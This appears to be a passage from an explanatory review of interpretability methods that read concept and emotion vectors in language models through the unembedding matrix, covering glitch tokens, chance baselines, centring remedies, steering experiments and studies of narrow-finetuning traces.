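Miyashita's method, published in May 2026, uses only the unembedding matrix. Singular value decomposition finds the directions along which the matrix's rows extend furthest and gives every token a coordinate on each direction. The tokens with the highest coordinates on a direction form its list. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the first direction's list contained punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and". Several directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B gave Korean characters.

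In Gemma 2 2B, the first direction gave English words with the long s, such as "myſelf". The rows of the top 20 tokens had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.88, compared with at most 0.30 in the leading directions of GPT-OSS-120B. Miyashita concludes that Gemma's training text contains many books from before the nineteenth century.

Land and Bartolo found many long-s tokens to be under-trained in the earlier Gemma models, which suggests the opposite explanation. Rows that have drifted the same way would also be very similar, so a cosine of 0.88 doesn't show that the model was trained on many old books. Miyashita also didn't subtract the average row first. The first direction is almost four times as strong as the second (409.66 against 107.16), so it may mostly reflect the offset that all the rows share. Repeating Land and Bartolo's prompts on Gemma 2 2B would help show which explanation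 is right. On either explanation, old spellings could fill the list for any concept whose vector points partly along this direction.

Miyashita also proposes a score for detecting glitch tokens, as many researchers call tokens that make a model behave erratically:

score(t) = Σ_k S_k |U_tk|,

where S_k is the strength of direction k and U_tk is the token's coordinate on it. Multiplying the two gives the dot product of the token's row with direction k, so the score adds up the absolute sizes of the row's coordinates. It is therefore mostly a measure of row length. A cut-off two standard deviations below the mean flags 2.17 percent of the vocabulary in Gemma 2 2B and 4.88 percent in GPT-OSS-120B. In GPT-OSS, the flagged tokens include reserved empty entries, Chinese lottery advertising and a well-known glitch token.

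A detector that flags short rows will miss under-trained tokens with long rows. The long-s tokens in Gemma have large coordinates on the strongest direction, so they should get high scores and be classed as normal. The strange tokens in GPT-2 XL could be missed for a similar reason. Miyashita hasn't yet compared the score with labelled lists of glitch tokens.

### How high can a meaningless match score?

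Even without any under-trained tokens, some token always comes first. A calculation with idealised rows shows how well it would match by chance. In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed vector and a randomly oriented row has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For the 4,608 dimensions of Gemma 2 27B, this is

1/√4,608 ≈ 0.015.

With 256,000 independent rows, the best match has an even chance of exceeding a given level when each row exceeds it with probability ln 2 / 256,000, or about 2.7 in a million. In a normal distribution, this level is 4.55 standard deviations above the mean, so the best cosine would typically be

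4.55 × 0.0147 ≈ 0.067.

The fifth-highest cosine for a meaningless vector would be about 0.061, so its top five tokens would have almost equal scores. A large gap after the first few tokens would therefore be an encouraging sign. A single meaningless vector would have a best cosine above 0.08 less than 1 percent of the time. But in a study of 171 emotions, there are 171 chances of a high score, so the highest cosine across all the lists would typically be about 0.081 even if every vector were meaningless.

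Real rows are not randomly oriented. If the rows and the concept vectors all lay within 500 of the 4,608 dimensions, the standard deviation of their cosines would be 0.045 and the highest cosine would typically be about 0.20. A cosine of 0.15 would then be unremarkable, although the idealised calculation makes it look impossible. A safer method is to draw a thousand random directions, project them through the model's actual unembedding matrix, and record the highest-scoring tokens and their scores.

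*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* describes an experiment of this kind with three million random directions and GPT-J's token embeddings. If every token were equally likely to rank first, each would do so about 60 times. The actual counts ranged from 0 to 1,760 with the real embeddings, compared with 16 to 146 with random rows. One real token therefore ranked first about 29 times as often as it would have if all tokens were equally likely.

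The ten most frequent winners included "gif", "kids" and accented capital vowels. Rumbelow and Watkins also list "gif" and "kids" among the GPT-J tokens farthest from the vocabulary average. Seeing one of these tokens in a readout would be weaker evidence than seeing a token that rarely wins.

At the other extreme, 510 tokens never won, including 85 of the 133 truly weird ones. The post suggests these lie inside the cloud formed by the other tokens. If a token's row is a weighted average of other rows, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. It can't be higher than all of them, so the token can never come first in a readout, however relevant it is. Of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, 72 also never won.

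These numbers may not apply to GPT-J's readouts. The post scores directions against the embedding matrix as if it were also the unembedding matrix, but Land and Bartolo list GPT-J as having separate matrices. The procedure is still sound if it uses the unembedding matrix.

### What each remedy can hide

**Centring and normalising the rows.** Yamagiwa and colleagues replace each row u_t with

(u_t − ū) / |u_t − ū|,

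where ū is the average row. Dividing by the length can keep meaningless tokens with long rows off the list, whereas centring alone would not change a ranking by dot product.

The distances that Rumbelow and Watkins measured suggest that the benefit of normalising depends on the model. GPT-2 XL has strange tokens almost twice as far from the average as a typical token, and dividing by the length would remove the advantage this gives them. In the matrix they measured for GPT-J, the strange tokens are only 0.06 units from the average. After subtracting the average from a matrix like that, normalising would magnify the strange tokens' rows about 16 times as much as a typical row, and tokens that could never reach the top of the list before might then do so. GPT-2 small has strange tokens of both kinds, with control characters close to the average and "soDeliveryDate" far from it. A researcher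 should therefore check the distances before normalising, and could exclude rows that are unusually close to the average.

Normalising also doesn't stop unused tokens from rising together, because it leaves their shared direction in place. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, a researcher can remove it from the concept vector by computing

v − (v · r) r.

This deals with the whole group at once, but it also deletes any real difference between categories along r. Since r points roughly away from the average final vector, that could include a real difference in how strongly the categories favour common words.

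Removing tokens that are rare in a reference corpus catches most under-trained tokens. But it can also remove fragments such as "desper", which can be rare because the whole word often has its own token. If the corpus is mostly English, useful foreign words would look rare too. A dictionary filter would also remove fragments. Excluding only the tokens that fail Land and Bartolo's test removes much less of the vocabulary, about 0.3 percent in Gemma 7B.

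A researcher can split the texts in half, make a separate readout from each half, and keep only the tokens that appear in both. For the Claude study's 1,200 stories per emotion, which cover 100 topics, it would be best to put 50 topics in each half so that shared topics can't make the readouts agree. Two random lists of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 256,000 would share only 0.0016 tokens on average.

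Agreement between the two halves of the data rules out sampling noise as the reason a token appears, but the token may still be meaningless. If the concept vector points away from the average final vector, the same unused tokens will rank higher in both halves. Some meaningful tokens will also fail the test. For example, "remorse" may narrowly make one list and "regret" the other.

**Shuffled categories.** Randomly reassigning the stories to emotions, and repeating this many times, shows how much each token's score varies when the categories mean nothing. If σ_t is the standard deviation of the token's score across the shuffles, the researcher can rank tokens by

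s_c(t) / σ_t

instead of by the score itself. Suppose that "etl" scores 7 and "guilt" scores 6, but that their scores vary by 4 and 1 in the shuffled data. The adjusted scores are 1.75 and 6, so "guilt" moves to the top. The adjustment corrects for long rows and also for directions in which the activations are especially noisy, which random directions would not reveal.

Each shuffled group contains a random mixture of real emotions, so σ_t includes some real emotional variation and slightly overstates the noise. This could hide words for emotions with weak vectors. Like split halves, shuffling doesn't filter out artefacts that are consistent within a category. If all the stories about guilt took place at night, "midnight" would pass both tests.

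A token that appears in the top or bottom 20 for many unrelated emotions is probably there because of its row in the unembedding matrix. A count of these appearances should include both ends of the lists, because centring forces a token that scores high for some emotions to score low for others. It should also account for how similar the emotions are. "Panic" might appear in most of the lists for the 29 emotions in Gemma's family of fear and overwhelm, and a filter that allowed only ten appearances would delete it from all of them.

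## Does the readout show what the activations encode?

When a paper prints "guilt", "conscience" and "shame" beneath a concept vector, a reader may take the list as evidence for any of three claims:

- The activations for guilty stories share this direction.
- Adding the direction makes the model more likely to write these words.
- The model uses the direction to represent guilt, for instance when it predicts what a guilty character will do next.

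The list is direct evidence only of which words the direction promotes. For a vector from a middle layer, even this evidence is approximate, because later layers can change the vector before it reaches the unembedding matrix.

Whether guilty stories share the direction needs separate evidence, because the arithmetic guarantees a weak version of the claim. The guilty centroid lies further along v than the overall mean does by

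m_c · v − m · v = v · v,

which is positive for any group of stories, including 1,200 picked at random. A fair test would use new stories that did not contribute to the centroid. It would also look at more than their average. If a hundred stories each score 1 along the direction, their mean score is 1. The mean is also 1 if ten stories score 10 and ninety score 0, but then most of the stories have nothing in common along v.

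To find out whether the model uses the direction, a researcher has to change the activations and look for effects beyond the listed words.

### When the list and the vector disagree

A vector can have a clear effect on the model and still decode to a meaningless list of words. For example, the averaged output of the translation heads in Gemma 3 can make the model translate a sentence, but it decodes to a list that includes unrelated words such as "Vegetation".

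The top tokens can also fit a vector's label when the vector encodes something else, which is harder to notice. The top five tokens for "sad" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are "mour", "grief", "tears", "lonely" and "crying". These fit sadness, but they would fit a vector for bereavement at least as well. The stories for every emotion cover the same 100 topics, but Claude may still have put a death into the sad ones more often than into the others. The scenario that Sofroniew and colleagues used to check the "sad" vector doesn't distinguish sadness from bereavement, because it is about a dog that died that morning. A better check would compare sad scenarios without a death, such as a friend moving abroad, with deaths that aren't sad, such as a villain's death in a comic story.

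Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that some confounds from the stories probably remain in their vectors, but they found that the vectors were generally most active in the parts of a story where the emotion is expressed or can be inferred. This is evidence against the vectors encoding background details such as a night-time setting, which would be present throughout. It is weaker evidence against them encoding bereavement, since the sadness in a story about a death is likely to be strongest where the death comes up.

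### Where the vectors are active

Comparing a concept vector with the model's activations on new text shows where the vector is active. The tokens on which it is active can differ from the tokens it promotes.

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 user messages for Claude that each suggest an emotion without naming it, such as one from someone who has just received an eviction notice. They measured Claude's activations at the colon before the assistant's reply. The vector for the intended emotion generally had a high cosine similarity to the activation. But the "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, including one about a break-in. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that this reflects Claude's tendency to reply with empathy. If so, an active "loving" vector at that colon may represent the emotion of the coming reply and not that of the message.

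They also varied a single number in an otherwise fixed message, such as the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The emotion vectors' activity changed with the dose, which is good evidence that the vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary.

The results for Gemma 2 27B are less clear. Hollowell ran the model on 47,274 documents from public text collections and found the token where each emotion vector was most active. For at least 52 percent of the 171 vectors, this token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". This is better than the 66 percent for random directions, but by less than one might expect from the cleaner word lists.

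A peak on a comma may be meaningful. Hollowell cites a 2023 finding by Curt Tigges and others that models summarise the sentiment of a passage at neutral positions such as punctuation and names. A comma after an angry clause could therefore hold more information about the anger than the word "furious". Hollowell's examples partly fit this, since the vectors are active across whole emotional phrases. But the vectors are also active on text with no clear link to the emotion, including contractions such as "didn't".

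When a document contained the emotion's own word, the peak fell on that word 6.1 percent of the time. This is probably well above chance, because a random position in a 500-token document would hit a single occurrence of the word 0.2 percent of the time. But it is far too low for a vector that only detects its own label. A broad representation of the emotion and a noisy one could both produce such a low figure, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

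Hollowell also reports that the similarity between two emotion vectors predicts how often they are active on the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.907. This sounds like strong confirmation, but much of it follows from the mathematics. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance between the scores of vectors v_a and v_b is

v_a · Σ v_b.

If activations varied equally in all directions, the correlation between the two scores would equal the cosine between their vectors. Similar vectors therefore tend to have correlated scores whether or not they represent emotions. Repeating the calculation for random directions with matching cosines would show how much of the 0.907 is specific to emotion.

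### Does adding the vector change behaviour?

Hollowell did not steer Gemma 2 27B, so the evidence about what centred vectors do comes from other models. Jorgensen and colleagues first steered GPT-2 small as it continued toxic comments. They used the average activation over "loving" texts written by GPT-3.5, with and without subtracting the mean activation over training text. They also tried an existing method, which subtracts the activation for "Hate" from the one for "Love". The centred vector gave the most positive and least toxic continuations. A centred vector made from non-toxic comments also reduced toxicity, but without making the text much more positive, so the choice of dataset gave some control over which property changed.

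A second experiment steered stories towards another genre by adding a centred vector at layer 3 of GPT-2 small. It measured success by counting words that occurred in only one genre's stories. The target genre's words became more frequent, but this mainly confirms that the vector promotes genre words, which a readout is already taken to show. The experiment also doesn't test the readable lists, because those came from layer 29 of GPT-2 XL.

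In one published example from Llama 2 7B, the fantasy vector seems to have changed a story's plot as well as its vocabulary. The story begins with a boy playing football. Without steering, he comes inside and says he wants to be a professional player. With the fantasy vector, he reports a strange creature in the garden, which turns out to be a fairy. This is only one example, however, and it could be an unusually good one.

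Centring helped most clearly with function vectors, which make a model carry out a task. With the right one, GPT-J-6B should answer "England:" with "London". The simplest way to make one is to average the activations over prompts that contain examples of the task. At layer 15, steering with this average gave 29.2 percent accuracy over six tasks. Subtracting the training-text mean raised this to 45.7 percent. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French, with small gains for antonyms, capitalisation, past tenses and plurals. Centring didn't help at every layer.

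The vector might work by promoting all capital cities equally. It can't work by promoting just one, because the correct answer is different for each country. Suppose that after "England:" the logits are 5 for "is", 4 for "London" and 2 for "Paris". A vector that adds 3 to every capital raises "London" to 7 and "Paris" to 5, so the model answers correctly. The original model already links England to London, and the vector only favours a type of word. A researcher could test this explanation by removing the part of the vector that lies along the unembedding rows for capital cities and checking whether the steering still works.

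The experiment on Claude's preferences is better evidence that a model uses its emotion vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose between every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" scored 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583. An activity's score correlated with how active the emotion vectors were on its description, at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

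Sofroniew and colleagues then added an emotion vector to the descriptions of half the activities and asked the questions again. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude chose an activity half the time before steering, it would choose it about 77 percent of the time with the "blissful" vector and about 15 percent with "hostile". Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with the correlation they had measured for each vector before steering.

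The researchers added the vector to the tokens that describe the activity, but Claude gives its answer, A or B, at a later position. A vector can directly affect the logits only at the position where it is added, and its influence can reach the answer only through attention. The direct push towards words such as "joy" therefore can't explain the result.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the model treats this direction as bliss in particular. Preference is a single scale, so a general pleasantness component shared by many emotion vectors could produce the same results, including the correlation of 0.85. A stricter test would compare emotions that are similarly unpleasant but should lead to different behaviour. For example, adding the "angry" vector should make confrontation more likely, while adding the "afraid" vector should make avoidance more likely. The steering may also have pushed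 the model into states it would not normally reach, because the researchers added a vector half as long as a typical activation, and did so at several layers.

### Does a readable vector steer better?

If the readout describes a vector's effect on the output, vectors that decode to the right word should steer better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested a closely related idea called the Linear Accessibility Profile. For prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of", Billa applied the logit lens at every layer and recorded how often the correct answer ranked first. The steering vector for an answer was the mean activation over prompts with that answer minus the mean over the other prompts. Billa added this vector to the activations on the other prompts and measured how much the answer's probability rose.

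Billa used 24 sets of prompts, each with a consistent template and two possible answers, on five models of up to 8 billion parameters. The best logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. But this accuracy was measured on ordinary activations, not on the steering vector. The steering vector's score for the target token is much closer to a readout, and it correlated less strongly with the effect, at 0.73 to 0.84 in three models.

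The high correlations are also partly due to the many sets with a lens accuracy near zero and almost no steering effect. These sets strengthen the correlation but don't show that the lens can rank the others. Among sets with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.50 to 0.52 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B, but still 0.84 to 0.93 in two Qwen models and Llama 3.1 8B. When Billa compared less uniform sets of prompts, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

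The evidence is also somewhat circular. The lens measures whether activations point towards a token, and the steering test measures whether that token becomes more likely. The results therefore support the claim that a vector promotes the tokens it decodes to, but they provide little evidence about whether a readable vector for guilt would make a character apologise.

Two exceptions show that the lens can mislead even on this narrow task. For odd and even numbers, lens accuracy was 0.27, but the steering vector ranked the target word "odd" 13,440th, and adding the vector raised the word's probability by only 0.003. For gender, the vector correctly pointed to "she", but the word's probability rose by only 0.012. Billa explains that "she" already had a probability of about 0.4, which left it less room to rise.

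Billa also tested whether the logit lens misses information in the activations. On geography prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the lens was right on at most 28 percent. Accuracy was 100 percent when Billa trained a small neural network to adjust the activations before they reached the unembedding matrix. The model itself answered only 60.1 percent of these prompts correctly, so the network probably learned some of the answers during training. The rest of the improvement could come from answers that the activations contain in a form the unembedding matrix can't decode.

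A simpler classifier could tell the groups of prompts apart with over 93 percent accuracy at every layer, including the first, but steering at early layers didn't change the target's probability. So a direction can reliably separate two groups of activations even when adding it has no measurable effect on the answer.

The lens was more useful for choosing a layer to steer. For four of five sets of prompts in Gemma 2 2B, steering at the layer with the highest lens accuracy gave at least 99.7 percent of the best possible effect. For the fifth set, geography, it gave 0.1 percent. In a separate demonstration, adding a Paris vector at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, the middle of the model, where lens accuracy was zero.

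Billa concludes that this kind of steering fails when a concept is present but not aligned with the unembedding matrix. That may be too general, because a refusal vector worked at the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B in Billa's own demonstration, and the function vectors in GPT-J-6B worked about halfway through the network. Billa attributes the refusal result to how well the vector separates the two groups (0.988), but the factual groups were also easy to separate at layers where steering failed. Later layers may have more ways to act on a vector for a broad behaviour such as refusal than on one for a one-word answer. A poor readout from a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that steering will fail.

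### What an average hides

Even a readout that describes the centroid perfectly can leave out much of what the individual activations contain. Suppose one coordinate measures surprise and another measures pleasantness. Half the surprised stories are about gifts, with activations of (1, 3), and half are about accidents, with activations of (1, −3). Their centroid is (1, 0), so the list would contain only words about surprise, even though the pleasantness coordinate has three times the magnitude of the surprise coordinate in every story. If 90 percent of the stories were about gifts, the centroid would be (1, 2.4), and the list might suggest delight.

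Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, used a model that keeps this variation. Their mixture of factor analysers divides the space of activations into regions and describes an activation in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + noise.

Here μ_k is the region's centroid, the columns of W_k are directions in which activations vary within the region, and z gives the activation's position along them. The model assumes z averages zero across the region, so averaging the activations would keep μ_k but lose all the variation described by W_k z.

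Shafran and colleagues fitted the mixture to 100 million activations from each of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, without labelling the regions in advance. They used up to 32,000 regions, with ten local directions per region. They also moved activations in Llama towards two centroids or along three of the local directions, and the table shows some of the tokens that became more likely.

| Change | Region for genres | Region for the word "National" |
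|---|---|---|
| Towards the centroid | "thriller", "horror", "sitcom", "romance" | "Association", "Institute", "Museum", "Infantry" |
| Along direction 1 | "fantasy", "tale", "RPG" | "Register", "Historic" |
| Along direction 2 | "sitcom", "television", "series" | "League", "Football", "Hockey" |
| Along direction 3 | "detective", "espionage", "spy" | "Commission", "Committee", "Congress" |

The genre centroid gives the broad theme, while the local directions separate fantasy, television and spy stories. Someone who saw only the tokens decoded from the centroid would not know that the activations also distinguish these subgenres.

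These centroids are not mean-centred. Shafran and colleagues treat them as absolute locations, and they steer by moving an activation part of the way towards one:

(1 − α)x + αμ_k = x + α(μ_k − x).

The offset that spoiled the raw lists in GPT-2 XL is less of a problem here because any offset that x and μ_k share cancels in the difference on the right-hand side. The offset is still present in μ_k itself, so a researcher who projected μ_k directly through the unembedding matrix would still need to subtract an overall mean.

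Averaging activations into a centroid loses some kinds of information more than others. Shafran and colleagues tested whether they could change a model's answers by replacing only the part of an activation that represents a particular fact. For a city's continent, country or language in Gemma 2 2B, centroids alone worked about as well as centroids combined with local directions. For the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80 to 39 percent without the local directions. A centroid may therefore show what kind of thing the model is processing, but not the details it needs to answer a question.

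Some concepts also cover more than one region. In a sample of 670 regions, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20 percent shared a theme with all three. In one example, separate regions for feelings such as happiness and surprise formed a larger area for emotions. If guilt also has several regions, its overall centroid could lie between them, where few real activations occur.

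A researcher who already has labelled stories doesn't need the full mixture to look for hidden variation. They could subtract the guilty centroid from each guilty story's vector, find the directions along which the remainders vary most, and project both ends of each direction through the unembedding matrix, since the sign of such a direction is arbitrary. In the Claude stories, topic would probably account for most of this variation, so it would help to subtract each topic's average over all the emotions first. The remaining variation might separate guilt about a lie from guilt about neglecting someone, which a single list for "guilty" would merge.

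### Other ways to read the same kind of vector

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the unembedding matrix with two other ways to turn an averaged difference into something readable. They studied 33 models that they or other researchers had trained further on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. At the middle layer, they subtracted the original model's activations from the retrained model's and averaged the differences separately for each of the first five token positions. The original model is therefore the baseline, as it was for the risk and safety vectors.

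They read each averaged difference in three ways:

1. **Logit lens.** They applied the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix.
2. **Patchscope.** This method, which Asma Ghandeharioun and others introduced in 2024, uses the model itself to decode a vector. The prompt contains several words, each followed by an arrow and the same word again. The researchers put the vector, suitably scaled, at the last position and see which token the model predicts next.
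3. **Steering.** They added the vector while the retrained model answered 20 ordinary requests, and compared the answers with the training texts.

A language model judged whether each of the top 20 tokens was relevant to the extra training. For the Patchscope, it judged 20 to 80 percent of the tokens relevant at the best position, depending on the type of training and the model. Minder and colleagues report weaker results for the logit lens. This makes sense for vectors from the middle layer, because the Patchscope runs them through the remaining layers, which the logit lens skips. The percentages may be too high, because the judge knew the subject of the training and its most common words.

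Steering produced text much like the training data. One Qwen 2.5 7B model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers steered it while asking for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response included "a cozy cat coffee". These cat-related words can't have been copied from the source texts, since neither the number sequences nor the unrelated web text was about cats.

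The token lists can still omit the most important part of what the activations encode. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top Patchscope tokens were "stocks", "these", "options", "investments" and "high". These tokens show that the topic is finance but not that the advice is reckless. The steered text was more informative because it included advice to triple one's risk.

Minder and colleagues tested whether the evidence was useful to someone who didn't know the answer by giving it to an AI agent based on GPT-5. The agent had to work out the purpose of the extra training, and a separate model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad subject. Other agents could only question the two models or read their ordinary answers.

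| Evidence | Questions allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token lists and steered text | 0 | 82 percent | 24 percent |
| Token lists and steered text | 5 | 91 percent | 30 percent |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39 percent | 1 percent |

This is closer to a blind test than anything published for the emotion lists. It shows that averaged differences can reveal the subject of a model's training to a reader who doesn't know it. But the agent saw the logit-lens tokens, the Patchscope tokens and the steered text together, so the success rates can't show how much the logit lens contributed.

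Narrow training is also an unusually easy case for the readout. When Minder and colleagues mixed the narrow training texts with an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents' average grades no longer rose above 2. Training a model for general conversation left few or no detectable traces. A concept that a model learned gradually from a varied corpus may be much harder to read than one it learned recently through narrow training.

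Their last experiment tested whether the retrained models were using the direction. Instead of adding the vector, they removed what the extra training had changed along it. If δ is the averaged difference scaled to length 1, they replaced the retrained model's activation h_new with

h_new − ((h_new − h_old) · δ) δ,

where h_old is the original model's activation for the same token. In all three models they tested, this made predictions worse on the special training texts. In two of the three, it also made predictions better on unrelated text, which suggests that the models had learned to apply the subject everywhere.

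For comparison, they repeated the procedure with differences between randomly chosen pairs of activations from the original model. This is a stricter control than a random direction, because the model may hardly respond to a random direction. These differences had much smaller effects on the special texts.

A similar experiment could test the vector for guilt. A researcher would set each activation's component along the vector to its average value while the model reads new stories, and measure how well the model predicts the text. If the model uses the direction to represent guilt, its predictions should get worse mainly where a character's guilt affects what happens next, even if the character never says "guilty" or "shame". If they get just as much worse in stories about grief or fear, the direction probably represents something broader than its word list suggests.
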